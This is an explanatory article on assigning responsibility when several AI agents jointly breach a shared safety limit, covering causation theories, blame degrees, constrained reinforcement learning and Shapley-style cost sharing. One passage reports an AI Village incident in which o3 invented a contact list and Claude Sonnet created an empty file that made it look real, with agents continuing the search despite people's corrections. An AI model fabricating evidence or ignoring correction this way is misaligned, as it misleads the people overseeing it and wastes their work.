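# Who is responsible for a shared safety constraint when several AI agents jointly cause harm

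## What does it mean for several agents to share a safety constraint?

A shared safety constraint is a limit on the combined effect of several agents' actions, such as a cap on the electricity that three buildings together draw from the grid or a ban on collisions between robots in a warehouse. An agent here is any system that observes its surroundings and acts on them to pursue a goal, such as a robot, the controller of a building's air conditioning, or a program built around a large language model that calls tools and sends messages. A joint violation is a breach of a shared constraint that results from the actions of more than one agent. It is usually clear who is responsible when one agent acts alone, but for joint violations, theories of causation, game theory, machine learning and tort law (the law of compensation for wrongful harm) each provide part of the answer.

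Suppose three agents, A, B and C, use the same online service, which fails if it receives more than 10 requests at once. A sends 6 requests, B sends 5 and C sends 5. The service receives 16 requests and goes down, and the outage costs 120 units of money. Each agent was allotted 3 requests. If all three had kept to their allotments, the service would have received 9 requests and stayed up. No agent sent enough requests to bring the service down alone, but each sent more than it should have. We can compare what each agent did with two possible baselines, sending nothing and keeping to its allotment.

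*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, describes a team of agents that share a fixed pool of credits for an outside service. The pool refills once a day. Each agent draws on it whenever that helps with its own task, and none has a reason to save. The credits run out long before the next refill, and every task stalls, including those of the agents that used little. Something similar could happen in any organisation that runs several agents on one account.

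### Forms of joint violation

In the request example, the agents' requests add up to a total that crosses a threshold. Each request does the same damage, whoever sends it, and the harm depends on how far the total exceeds the limit. Water drawn from a reservoir and load on a transmission line work the same way. Reid and colleagues also point to GovSim, a benchmark in which language models draw on a simulated fishery or pasture. Given neutral instructions, the models quickly used up the resource in most rounds, though a sustainable strategy was available.

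Some harms are possible only when agents combine their capabilities. Suppose one agent can read customer records but can't send anything out of the company, while a second can email anyone but can't see the records. Neither can leak the records alone, but together they can. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, states this pattern as a small theorem: if a forbidden capability requires two others at once, and each of two agents holds only one of those, then each agent is safe by itself but the pair is not. Spera grants that the mathematics is old, but it means that a company that checks its agents one by one and then connects them has no guarantee that the combined system is safe. Spera also found that 42.6% of 900 tool-use runs from public benchmarks contained a step that needed several earlier results at once. That figure measures how common the structure is, not how often it causes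 harm. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for agents that can send one another numbers, by constructing pairs in which each agent alone is safe on every input but the two together are not.

Sometimes, too, any one of the agents would have caused the harm by itself. Suppose two planning agents in a factory each order the same robot arm into a space where a worker is standing, and either order is enough to cause the accident. Causal theorists call this overdetermination. It complicates responsibility because each planner's maker can truthfully say that the accident would have happened anyway. In *Audita*, a proposal for tamper-evident records of the commands that agents give one another, Du and Chen (2026) object that existing methods for tracing failures name a single culprit even in these cases. They also discuss commands whose effects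 never reached the outcome, which can make an agent look responsible when it is not, and omissions, such as a supervising agent's failure to send a halt command when it should have.

In a chain, one agent's output becomes another's input. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, OpenAI's model o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look the list up, Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, and every agent that later came across the file treated it as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for four days, while people kept telling them there was nothing to find. The harm in this case was wasted time, but it could be an injury if the chain ended in a machine. Du and Chen imagine a false instruction that passes through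 three delegations before any motor moves. They call an agent that faithfully relays what it received a "conduit", to distinguish it from the agent that started the problem. Claude Sonnet would not quite be a conduit, because it created the file that made the invented list look real.

### The constrained decision problem

Engineers who train agents write a shared constraint into an optimisation problem. A policy is a rule that gives, for each thing an agent may observe, the probability of each action it may take. The joint policy π collects the policies of all the agents. At every step the team earns a reward r, a number for how well the work is going, and incurs a cost c, a number, never negative, for how much of the constraint it has used up or broken. The budget d is the most cost the team may run up. In the version that Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026), in *SafeDiSTL*, use for cooperating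 robots, the problem is to choose π so as to

maximise E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]  subject to  E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d.

Here sₜ is the situation at step t, aₜ is the list of all the agents' actions at that step, γ is a factor between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less, and E is the average over all random outcomes. The goal is to find the joint policy with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost is at most d.

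One could instead drop the constraint and subtract a penalty from the reward for each breach. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that such penalties can encourage safe behaviour but rarely guarantee it. A large enough reward can outweigh a penalty, whereas under a constraint no reward makes up for exceeding the cost budget.

For the online service, r might count the requests that get an answer, and c might be 1 whenever the total exceeds 10 and 0 otherwise, with d set to 0. Or c might be the number of requests above 10, which is 6 in the example. The choice matters because the all-or-nothing cost treats a total of 11 as being as bad as a total of 16, so an agent that cuts back from 6 requests to 4 while the others don't change gets no sign that it has helped.

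A limit on expected safety events applies to a policy's average over many runs, while liability attaches to the one run that went wrong. Cao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bears the Burden?*, train four simulated cars under a common limit of one safety event per thousand steps. Cars that keep to that limit still have accidents, and in the real world somebody would have to pay for each one.

Zheng and colleagues give the whole team a single reward. Cao and colleagues give each agent its own reward and make the agents share only the cost, which is closer to the situation of A, B and C if they work for different companies. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) uses the similar example of traffic, where drivers have their own destinations but must all follow the rules of the road.

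Nothing in this problem determines who must adjust. To get back down to 10 requests, A, B and C have to give up 6 between them, and there are 26 ways to split that in whole requests. For example, A can give up all six, each agent can give up two, or B can give up everything and C one. All 26 splits satisfy the constraint, and if every request is worth the same, they all earn the same total reward. If some requests are worth more than others, maximising the team's total reward will favour some splits, but it will choose them by value, regardless of fault. An agent with a reward of its own has no reason to accept that choice.

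Cao and colleagues describe two delivery robots at a narrow corridor, one of which carries an urgent package. They avoid a collision if either robot waits. Zheng and colleagues describe three robots carrying one load towards an obstacle. The team's cost measures how badly the load went astray, but it doesn't show which robot should have pushed sideways while the other two kept going. Training methods therefore need something extra, usually a multiplier, which sets the penalty for each unit of the common cost, and sometimes penalty shares, which divide that penalty among the agents.

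Allotments are another way to fill the gap. *Dual-Quadruped Collaborative Transportation in Narrow Environments via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies two four-legged robots that carry a load together. It splits the team's total cost limit into a budget for each robot, much as the limit of 10 requests became three allotments of 3. But the split is a separate decision that the constraint does not dictate, since allotments of 6, 2 and 2 would have protected the service just as well. An agent can also exceed its own allotment without breaking the common limit. If B and C are idle, A's 6 requests are twice its allotment of 3 but harm nobody.

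### Three senses of owning a constraint

Saying that a party "owns" a constraint can mean that it caused the breach, that it must give way to prevent one, or that it must pay afterwards. People switch between these meanings without noticing, which causes a good deal of the argument about responsibility for AI systems.

Causing and giving way differ first in time. *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility* (2023) calls responsibility backward-looking when an agent has produced a past state of affairs, and forward-looking when the agent has a duty to bring one about. Heitzig and Hiller (2020) similarly separate the question of who is to blame for climate changes that are already inevitable from the question of who has to act now. The answers can differ, since a country that emitted little in the past may have the cheapest means of cutting emissions today. One principle, which Notre Dame Philosophical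 Reviews' review of *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* discusses, assigns the duty to whoever is in the best position to bring the result about, without reference to fault. Causing an outcome need not involve knowledge. In *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021) define causal responsibility, which covers players who brought an outcome about without knowing it, and strategic responsibility, which takes account of what each player knew.

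Paying for harm is also a separate responsibility, if only because an AI agent has no money. Reid and colleagues observe that dismissal and legal liability do not deter agents, and they want an identifiable party to answer for each agent. That party will usually be the operator, the person or company that deploys the agent and on whose behalf it acts. It may also be an insurer or the vendor that built the agent.

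In a single incident, one agent can be the cause, another can be the one that should have given way, and the operator of a third can be liable for the whole loss, without contradiction. Suppose a bug made A repeat its requests, and we treat A as the cause of the outage because B and C together sent exactly 10, which the service would have survived. (Measuring the agents against their allotments may lead to a different finding.) Suppose also that C's requests were for a backup that could have waited until night without loss, so C should have given way. If A's operator is bankrupt and C's operator is beyond the reach of the courts, B's operator may have to pay the full 120 under joint and several liability, which lets the victim recover the whole loss from any one of the wrongdoers.

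Negligence law already separates some of these questions. Du and Chen use its four headings in their reports: which duties were in force, who breached them, whether the breach made a difference, and how much harm occurred. An auditor can then report that an agent broke a rule but that the breach made no difference, which isn't possible in a report that only names a culprit.

Several individuals' actions can also lead to an outcome for which none of them is responsible, which Braham and van Hees call a responsibility void. They use the related term fragmentation for cases where different individuals are responsible for different features of the outcome. Both belong to what political theorists call the problem of many hands, which Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, expect to make accountability hard to track in large systems of AI agents. Even if nobody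 is causally responsible, the service was still down and somebody has still lost 120.

### What to ask of an allocation

Anyone dividing responsibility for a harm among several agents needs criteria for a good division. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) lists conditions for dividing blame when a team does worse than the best it could have achieved. Four of these conditions apply directly to the request example.

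The shares should add up to the harm, which the three authors call efficiency, so the shares of A, B and C must total 120. An agent that made no difference should bear nothing (invariance), so a fourth agent that sent no requests would bear nothing. This applies only if the agent makes no difference whatever combination of other agents is present. In the factory, either planner's order changes nothing while the other's order stands, but it matters if the other's is removed, so invariance doesn't exempt either planner.

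Symmetry requires that equals receive equal blame. B and C each sent 5 requests against an allotment of 3, so they must bear the same amount. Together with efficiency, this leaves only A's share to choose. If A bears 60, B and C bear 30 each. Finally, an agent's blame should not go up if it changes to a policy that gives the team an equal or better result while the others carry on as before. Triantafyllou and colleagues call this performance monotonicity and introduced it because the older literature on cost sharing typically left it out.

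Each condition seems mild, but it is hard to satisfy them all at once. A rule that blames nobody satisfies every condition except the requirement that the agents' shares of blame add up to the total. The Shapley value, which averages an agent's contribution over all the orders in which the agents might have joined, meets that requirement and treats equal contributors alike, but Triantafyllou and colleagues show that it can assign an agent more blame after the agent has improved.

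How much each condition matters depends on which sense of ownership is meant. Payments have to add up to the total, because the money has to come from somewhere. For findings about causes, Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* assigns each voter a degree of responsibility for an election result, lower in an 11–0 win than in a 6–5 win, and these degrees need not sum to one. A rule about giving way is meant to change what agents do next time, so its shares can probably miss the total by a little, but the rule defeats its purpose if it makes an agent worse off for behaving more safely.

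## Who caused a harm that no agent would have caused alone?

Lawyers usually start with the but-for test, under which an act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. In the request example, A, B and C sent 6, 5 and 5 requests to a service that fails above 10. Without A's requests the total is 10 and the service stays up, so A is a but-for cause. Without B's requests the total is still 11, so B is not a but-for cause, and neither is C, even though B and C together sent 10 of the 16 requests. This result for B and C depends on A's sixth request. If A had sent only 5, removing any one agent would have left exactly 10, and all three would have been but-for causes.

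The test does worse when a harm is overdetermined. In the factory with two planning agents, neither order is a but-for cause, because the other was enough to cause the harm. Similarly, no single vote decided the 11–0 election that Chockler and Halpern describe. They also discuss a well-known case in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock gets there first. Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later, so Suzy's throw fails the but-for test even though it plainly broke the bottle. The same problem arises if one planner's order reaches the arm a second before the other's.

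### Causes under a contingency

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl keep the but-for idea and apply it in altered circumstances. They describe a situation with structural equations, which each give one variable's value in terms of others. For the online service, let a, b and c be the numbers of requests, let the total be T = a + b + c, and let D be 1 if T is above 10 and 0 otherwise. To see what would have happened if B had sent nothing, we set b to 0, leave a and c unchanged, and solve the equations again. The total is then 11, so D is still 1.

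In the version that Chockler and Halpern use, an act has to meet three conditions to be a cause of an outcome:

- The act and the outcome both happened.
- There is some contingency, meaning a change to other variables, under which the outcome depends on the act. With the contingency in place, the outcome still occurs if the act stays as it was, and does not occur if the act changes.
- The cause is minimal, with nothing in it that could be left out. Otherwise "Suzy threw a rock and sneezed" would count as a cause of the broken bottle.

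B meets these conditions under the contingency that C sends nothing. A and B then send 11 requests in total and the service fails, but if B also sends nothing, the total is 6 and the service survives. C is a cause for the same reason, under the contingency that B sends nothing. All three agents therefore caused the outage.

The second condition also requires that the outcome still occur under the contingency when any of the intermediate events are reset to what actually happened. This rules out Billy's throw as a cause. If Suzy doesn't throw, Billy's throw seems to determine whether the bottle breaks, but his rock never actually hit the bottle, and restoring that fact leaves the bottle whole. The test gives this result only if the model has separate variables for throwing and hitting. In a cruder model without them, both throws are causes. An investigator with a log of the commands that two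 agents sent, but no record of which command moved the arm, would have to use the cruder model.

One of several versions of the definition, in Halpern's *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), allows only contingencies that hold other variables at their actual values. Under this version, B's and C's requests are a cause only together, and each agent's requests are part of that cause. Halpern finds that what people ordinarily call causes are often parts of causes in this sense. He knows of no convincing argument that any one definition is the right one, and says the most anyone can do is show that a definition is useful.

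The legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set") gives a similar result in the request example. Together, A's 6 requests and B's 5 are enough to bring the service down, but neither is enough alone, so both agents pass. C passes in the same way when paired with A. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, sets out conditions under which a version of this test agrees with the Halpern-Pearl definition.

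### Degrees of responsibility and the choice of baseline

It isn't very informative to hear that all three agents caused the outage. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a degree of responsibility,

1 / (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the act a but-for cause. An act that is not a cause has degree 0. In a 6–5 election each winning vote already decides the result, so k is 0 and the degree is 1. In an 11–0 election five other voters must switch first, so the degree is 1/6, and at 1001–0 it is 1/501.

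Suppose the alternative for each agent is to send nothing. A is a but-for cause without any other change, so its degree is 1. B becomes a but-for cause after one change, which is that C sends nothing, so B's degree is 1/2. C's degree is also 1/2, because C becomes a but-for cause if B sends nothing. The three degrees add up to 2. They measure how close each act came to being decisive, not each agent's share of a total.

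Now suppose the alternative is for each agent to keep to its allotment of 3. The total is 13 if only A cuts back, and 14 if only B or only C does. If two agents cut back, the total is still at least 11 requests, and it falls to 9 only when all three cut back. So no agent is a but-for cause, k is 2 for each agent, and each has degree 1/3.

The outage is the same, but A, previously the only but-for cause, now has the same causal status as the others. The harm is also now overdetermined. If any two agents had kept to 3 requests each, the total would still have been 12 with A's 6 or 11 with either other agent's 5, so any one agent's excess was enough to cause the outage. Whether any agent would have caused the harm alone therefore depends on the baseline.

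The choice between these two baselines is normative, so more logging cannot settle it. Sending nothing is a reasonable baseline for an agent that had no right to use the service, and the allotment is a better one for an agent entitled to its 3 requests. In their 2021 work on blame, Triantafyllou and colleagues use a third baseline, the best result the team could have achieved together.

Causal theorists face the same problem, which they discuss in terms of normality. Halpern argues that structural equations alone can't settle what caused what, and adds a theory of defaults, which describes what normally happens. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), the degree of responsibility can depend on a ranking of situations by how normal they are. Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1 if the model admits the unusual case where she doesn't throw and Billy's perfectly aimed rock still misses,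 and 1/2 if it doesn't. Someone has to decide what counts as normal, and for AI agents that will often be the operator who set the allotments, who may also be a party to the dispute.

A further objection is that the formula counts the changes needed but ignores their size. Chockler and Halpern imagine a porch that can bear 999 pounds. One person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on it, another dumps 100, and it collapses. They give each person degree 1/2 and suggest that weights would put more responsibility on the first. But by their own definition both degrees are 1, since removing either load alone would have kept the porch standing. Their weighted formula divides the act's weight by the combined weight of the act and the other changes needed. No other changes are needed here, so both degrees stay at 1.

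When the allotment is the baseline, weights do help with the online service. If each agent's weight is the number of requests it sent, A's degree is 6/16 and B's and C's are 5/16 each. Without weights, the formula also doesn't account for how many others were equally decisive, so the only voter in a 1–0 election and a winning voter in a 100–99 election both get degree 1. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name than "degree of responsibility".

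Courts don't reduce damages in line with this degree of responsibility. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that under a standard principle of American tort law, a wrongdoer's responsibility does not shrink because someone else also caused the injury. English courts sometimes accept a material contribution to the harm as enough when the but-for test fails. The formula describes people's judgements better than it describes the law. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of social science research, reports experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which participants assigned responsibility to members of a group playing a triangle-counting game. A modified form of Chockler and Halpern's model predicted their answers better than a simple counterfactual model or one that scored players by the size of their errors. This is some evidence that the degree captures an ordinary idea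 of responsibility, but ordinary judgements may be a poor guide to what an agent or its operator should owe.

### What the agents believed, and what it would have cost to act otherwise

The degree of responsibility assumes that all the facts are known. Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of blame as its average degree of responsibility across the situations it thought possible before it acted, weighted by how probable it thought each one was. In their example, only one member of a ten-person firing squad has a live bullet, and nobody knows which. The one with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

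Suppose B thought it 80% likely that A and C were idle, in which case its own 5 requests would do no harm, and 20% likely that they were sending 6 and 5 requests. Compared with sending nothing, B's blame is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.1. If B could have checked a log that showed the others at work, one might instead use the beliefs B should have had, which gives 1/2. Chockler and Halpern make this point about a doctor who prescribes a drug without checking for high blood pressure.

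Some legal theories use the beliefs that are reasonable after the event, which can change the damages. In an example that Chockler and Halpern take from Glenn Shafer, a farmer's insecticide raises a neighbour's risk of catching a cold from 20% to 30%, and a cold costs $300. Before anyone is ill, the expected harm from spraying is $30. Once the neighbour has a cold, the chance that the spraying caused it is one in three, which suggests damages of $100.

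Even a well-informed agent may have had no reasonable alternative. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, therefore take cost into account. In a slightly simplified form, an agent's blameworthiness for doing a when it could have done a′ is

δ × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N.

Here δ is how much more likely the agent thought the bad outcome was under a than under a′ (or zero, if it was no more likely), c is an action's expected cost to the agent, and N is a number larger than any of the costs. A larger N makes cost less of an excuse. The agent's overall blameworthiness is the highest value across all alternatives a′.

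This definition fails when everybody expects everybody else to misbehave. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, describe 100 fishermen on a lake whose fish will die out if at least 10 of them overfish. Each is nearly certain that 10 others will overfish, concludes that restraint is pointless, and overfishes too. δ is close to 0 for each fisherman, so by this definition nobody is to blame, although the group plainly is. One also cannot call their beliefs unreasonable, because they came true.

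Friedenberg and Halpern apply the same formula to groups. They compare how likely the harm was as things stood with how likely it would have been had the group coordinated, and count the cost of coordinating. Suppose A, B and C were all sure that the service would fail, and that a shared counter of requests would have prevented this at a cost of 20. With N set at 100, the group's blameworthiness is 1 × (100 − 20)/100 = 0.8. If the agents had no means of communicating, the cost would be very high and the group's blameworthiness close to 0. That seems fair to the agents, but the operators may well be the ones who decided that the agents couldn't communicate.

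Friedenberg and Halpern use the Shapley value to divide a group's blameworthiness among its members. In their example, a seven-member committee needs four votes to pass a bill everyone wants, but five members vote no. One of the five believes that each colleague was 60% likely to vote yes, and that lobbying by n members would have cost 100n and raised everyone's chance of voting yes by 5n percentage points. This member also believes that changing their own vote would have cost another 2,000. Given these beliefs, the group's blameworthiness is about 0.390 and the member's own is 0.073. If changing the vote would have cost only 500, the member's blameworthiness rises to 0.120. A member with the original beliefs who voted yes still has a blameworthiness of 0.022, because they also failed to lobby.

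The figures depend heavily on beliefs. If a member thinks lobbying is less effective, at 3n points instead of 5n, the group's blameworthiness falls to 0.317, but the member's own rises slightly, to 0.079, because their vote now matters more. Friedenberg and Halpern leave open whose beliefs and costs to use. This is a serious gap for AI agents, since a developer who can shape what an agent believes can also shape how blameworthy it looks. Friedenberg and Halpern also report an objection from the philosopher David Cooper, who compares collective responsibility to the taste of a stew, which no single ingredient accounts for. On that view, a group can be to blame even if there is no correct way to divide the blame among its members.

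### Acts spread over time

Friedenberg and Halpern give each agent a single action, but agents that work together usually act many times and react to one another. In *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) study causation in a standard model of such teams. At each step, every agent observes part of the situation, updates its information state (whatever its policy uses from the past) and acts. Triantafyllou et al. replay a run with one action changed and every chance event kept the same. Different models of chance can fit the same probabilities but give different outcomes in the replay, so the choice of model can change which agents count as causes.

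The older definitions give odd results when a later choice depends on an earlier one. Suppose an assassin can poison a victim's water at either of two moments, and will use the second only if the water isn't poisoned yet. The assassin poisons it at the first moment and the victim dies. Without that act, the victim would still have died, because the assassin would have poisoned the water at the second moment. The but-for definition therefore counts the cause as the first poisoning together with the decision not to poison at the second moment. The modified Halpern-Pearl definition avoids this by holding the second decision fixed.

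But the definition has trouble with another case. A bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water, and the assassin, who is watching, puts poison in the wine. If the antidote had been in the wine and the poison had stayed there, the victim would have lived, so the bodyguard's choice counts as a cause of the death. But the assassin would then have poisoned the water instead. A security agent that guards one of two entrances while an attacker watches is in the same position. Triantafyllou and colleagues show that taking normality into account doesn't solve the problem, because with a natural ranking of what is normal, nothing counts as a cause of the death.

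The paper's own definition starts from a but-for cause, a minimal set of actions that would have had to change to prevent the outcome, and divides those actions into a cause and a contingency. An action belongs to the cause if its agent would have been in the same information state in the changed run, and to the contingency otherwise. In the first example the cause is the first poisoning, and in the second it is the assassin's choice of the wine.

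Triantafyllou and colleagues compared the definitions using a two-against-two version of the card game Goofspiel, in which players bid cards for prizes. For each of five game lengths, they analyzed 50 games that the team under study had failed to win. They counted an action as misclassified if its category differed from the one given by their own proposed standard. In games where the team's two agents took 12 actions between them, the Halpern-Pearl definition misclassified at least 2 actions in at least half the games, and the but-for definition misclassified at least 3. Correcting such errors changed the agents' degrees of responsibility by up to 50% to 112% in total, depending on how the degrees were calculated. Because the errors were judged by the researchers' own standard, the experiment shows that the definitions often disagree, and by a lot, but not which is better.

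They also found that Chockler and Halpern's degree perversely makes an assassin less responsible for being willing to try again. An assassin who would have poisoned the water only once has degree 1, while one who would have tried again has degree 1/2, because one more action has to change before the first becomes decisive. A software agent programmed to retry would have its degree lowered in the same way. In their replacement, an agent's degree is a weighted average of fractions m/k, one for each cause the agent took part in. Here m is the number of the agent's own actions in the cause, and k is the number of actions in the cause plus the number of other agents' actions in its contingency. Under this definition, both assassins have degree 1.

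The weights are still a matter of choice. One five-round game that ended in a 0–0 draw had 19 combinations of cause, contingency and alternative action. Most of the responsibility moved from one agent to the other as the weights took more of this information into account.

All this assumes that the investigator knows every agent's policy and every chance event. The search for causes also went through all the alternatives one by one. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023) instead uses Monte Carlo tree search to concentrate on the more promising alternatives. Some difficulty is unavoidable. Chockler and Halpern proved that computing a degree of responsibility is at least as hard as any problem in the class NP, even when every variable has only two values. In general it is harder still, unless some standard conjectures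 are false.

### Chance, and agents that plan around responsibility

When outcomes depend on chance, an agent may make a harm more likely without making it certain. *Responsibility-aware Strategic Reasoning in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu, Najib and Oren, 2025) adapts two ideas from *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* (Parker, Grandi and Lorini, 2023). An agent is actively responsible for an avoidable outcome if, given what it did, the others could not have prevented the outcome. It is passively responsible if it could have prevented the outcome, given what the others did, which is close to the but-for test. Mu and colleagues turn both into degrees of responsibility by comparing probabilities, and let agents weigh them against reward when they plan. But in an 11–0 election, no voter is responsible in either sense. Parker and colleagues had already noted that both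 notions can fail under overdetermination.

Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, start from the NESS test instead. An agent bears responsibility if it belongs to some group whose strategies guarantee the outcome but would not guarantee it without that agent's. To measure the degree of responsibility, they define v(G) as the probability of the harm when the agents in group G stick to what they did and the others do their best to prevent it. An agent's degree is the average change in v when it joins a group, weighted as in the Shapley value.

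Their example has two self-driving cars approaching a snowy junction, one heading west and one heading north. If the westbound car brakes, it fails to stop with probability 0.2. For the northbound car the figure is 0.6. In fact neither brakes, and they crash. With both cars' strategies fixed, v is 1. With only the westbound car's fixed, the northbound car would brake, and v is 0.6. With only the northbound car's fixed, v is 0.2. If both were free to brake, they would crash only if both failed to stop, which has probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The degrees are therefore

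westbound: ½ (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ (1 − 0.2) = 0.64

northbound: ½ (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ (1 − 0.6) = 0.24.

The westbound car bears more responsibility because it had the better chance of stopping. The degrees of responsibility add up to 0.88. The other 0.12 is the risk that would have remained whatever the cars did, and Mu and Najib assign it to nobody. They prove that the degrees always add up to the avoidable part of the risk and meet the conditions of symmetry and invariance.

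This strict baseline assumes that agents outside the group would do everything possible to prevent the harm, however much they lost by doing so. For A, B and C, that means sending nothing, unless the model rules out sending less than the allotment.

Mu and Najib then give each agent a utility equal to its expected payoff minus λ times its degree of responsibility, where λ sets how much responsibility matters. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent gains by changing its own. If the westbound car brakes while the other doesn't, its degree of responsibility falls from 0.64 to 0 by the same formula. With λ at 10, its penalty falls by 6.4, so it will brake if braking reduces its expected payoff by less than 6.4. The penalty can therefore change behaviour before any crash if the agents know how responsibility will be assigned.

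A definition based on probabilities can also cover harms that never happen. *Reasoning about group responsibility for exceeding risk threshold in one-shot games* presents a logic for holding agents responsible when they make an unsafe outcome unacceptably likely, whether or not it occurs. An example would be two cars that skid through the junction and miss each other by luck.

Computing these degrees takes memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and Mu and Najib show that the same holds for finding an equilibrium when the outcome is reaching or avoiding certain states. Their algorithm can still take a long time, because it goes through every group of the other agents, which for a team of 20 means 524,288 groups for each agent. They also assume that an agent's choice depends only on the current state. A language-model agent that acts on a long conversation fits that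 assumption only if the state includes the whole conversation, which makes the number of possible states enormous.

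## How can blame for one harm be divided into shares?

Degrees of responsibility don't have to add up to a fixed total, so they don't determine how to split the outage's bill of 120. Cooperative game theory, which studies how a group can divide what its members jointly gain or owe, has several formulas for calculating each member's share. Triantafyllou and colleagues compare them in their 2021 work on blame.

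The formulas all start from the same quantity. Take any group S of agents, and suppose that its members had kept to the baseline while everyone else did what they actually did. Δ(S) is the harm this would have avoided. With "send nothing" as the baseline, only A is a but-for cause, so Δ(A) is 120 and Δ(B) and Δ(C) are 0. Every group of two or three agents has a Δ of 120. (Triantafyllou and colleagues instead let the members of S switch to whatever would have been best for the team, given what the others did.)

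### Four formulas

The marginal contribution charges each agent for the harm it could have avoided by itself:

βᵢ = Δ({i}).

Here βᵢ is the blame assigned to agent i. This method applies the but-for test and expresses the result as an amount of blame, so A bears 120, and B and C bear nothing.

For the Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, imagine that the agents switch to the baseline one at a time. Each agent is charged for the harm that its own switch avoids, averaged over all the orders in which they could switch:

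βᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ Δ(S ∪ {i}) − Δ(S) ].

The sum runs over all groups S that don't include agent i, n is the number of agents, and |S| is the number of agents in S. Three agents can switch in six orders. A's switch prevents the outage whenever A switches first or second, which happens in four of the six orders, so A bears 80. B's switch prevents it only in the order C, B, A, and C's only in the order B, C, A, so each bears 20.

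The Banzhaf index, which the lawyer John Banzhaf devised to measure voting power, uses the same differences but gives every group the same weight, 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. A makes a difference to three of the four groups it could join (the empty group, B alone and C alone), so it bears 90. B makes a difference only when it joins C alone, so it bears 30, and by symmetry so does C. The shares total 150, which is more than the harm.

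Triantafyllou and colleagues add a formula of their own, average participation. They call an agent pivotal if it makes a difference to at least one group. For a pivotal agent,

βᵢ = Σ [ 1 / (2ⁿ − 1) ] × Δ(S ∪ {i}) / p(S ∪ {i}),

where p counts the pivotal agents in a group. Other agents bear nothing. In effect, the formula takes each possible group, divides what it could have avoided equally among its pivotal members, and averages the results over all groups. A bears 40, and B and C bear about 22.9 each, which leaves about 34 of the 120 unassigned.

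The results change if the baseline is the allotment of 3 requests. The agents then avoid the outage only if all three cut back, so Δ is 120 for the whole team and 0 for every smaller group.

| Method | Baseline: send nothing (A, B, C) | Total | Baseline: allotment (A, B, C) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 120, 0, 0 | 120 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 80, 20, 20 | 120 | 40, 40, 40 | 120 |
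| Banzhaf index | 90, 30, 30 | 150 | 30, 30, 30 | 90 |
| Average participation | 40, 22.9, 22.9 | 85.7 | 5.7, 5.7, 5.7 | 17.1 |
| Split by use | 45, 37.5, 37.5 | 120 | 45, 37.5, 37.5 | 120 |

The last row divides the bill in proportion to the requests each agent sent. This needs no baseline or hypothetical cases, but it does not account for the limit. If one agent had sent 11 requests and the other 5, the first agent's requests alone would have brought the service down, yet a split by use would still charge the second agent 37.5.

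Under the Shapley value, A bears four times as much as B despite sending only one more request. If A had sent 5, each agent would bear 40, so A's sixth request doubles its own share and halves everyone else's. The result also depends on what counts as one agent. Suppose A's operator had run two agents that sent 3 requests each. Any three of the four agents would then exceed the limit together, but no two would, so each would bear 30, and A's operator would owe 60 instead of 80. Because copying a software agent costs little, dividing blame by agent gives operators a reason to split one agent into several.

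### Conditions that cannot all hold

Triantafyllou and colleagues judge the formulas by more conditions than the four described earlier. They also consider a method called max-efficient rationality, which assigns as much blame as possible without blaming any group for more harm than it could have avoided.

| Condition | What it requires | Methods that meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Total blame never exceeds the harm | Shapley, average participation, max-efficient rationality |
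| Efficiency | Total blame equals the harm | Shapley |
| Rationality | No group bears more than it could have avoided by itself | Max-efficient rationality |
| Symmetry | Equal contributors bear equal blame | Marginal contribution, Shapley, Banzhaf, average participation |
| Invariance | An agent that never makes a difference bears nothing | All five |
| Contribution monotonicity | Blame depends only on the differences an agent makes to groups, and never falls when they grow | Marginal contribution, Shapley, Banzhaf |
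| Performance monotonicity | An agent's blame never rises when it switches to a policy that is at least as good for the team | Marginal contribution |

The Shapley value is the only method that is efficient, symmetric and contribution-monotonic. Triantafyllou and colleagues adapt this result from a 1985 theorem by the economist Peyton Young. In the request example, the Shapley value violates the rationality property, because B bears 20 although it could not have avoided any of the harm by itself.

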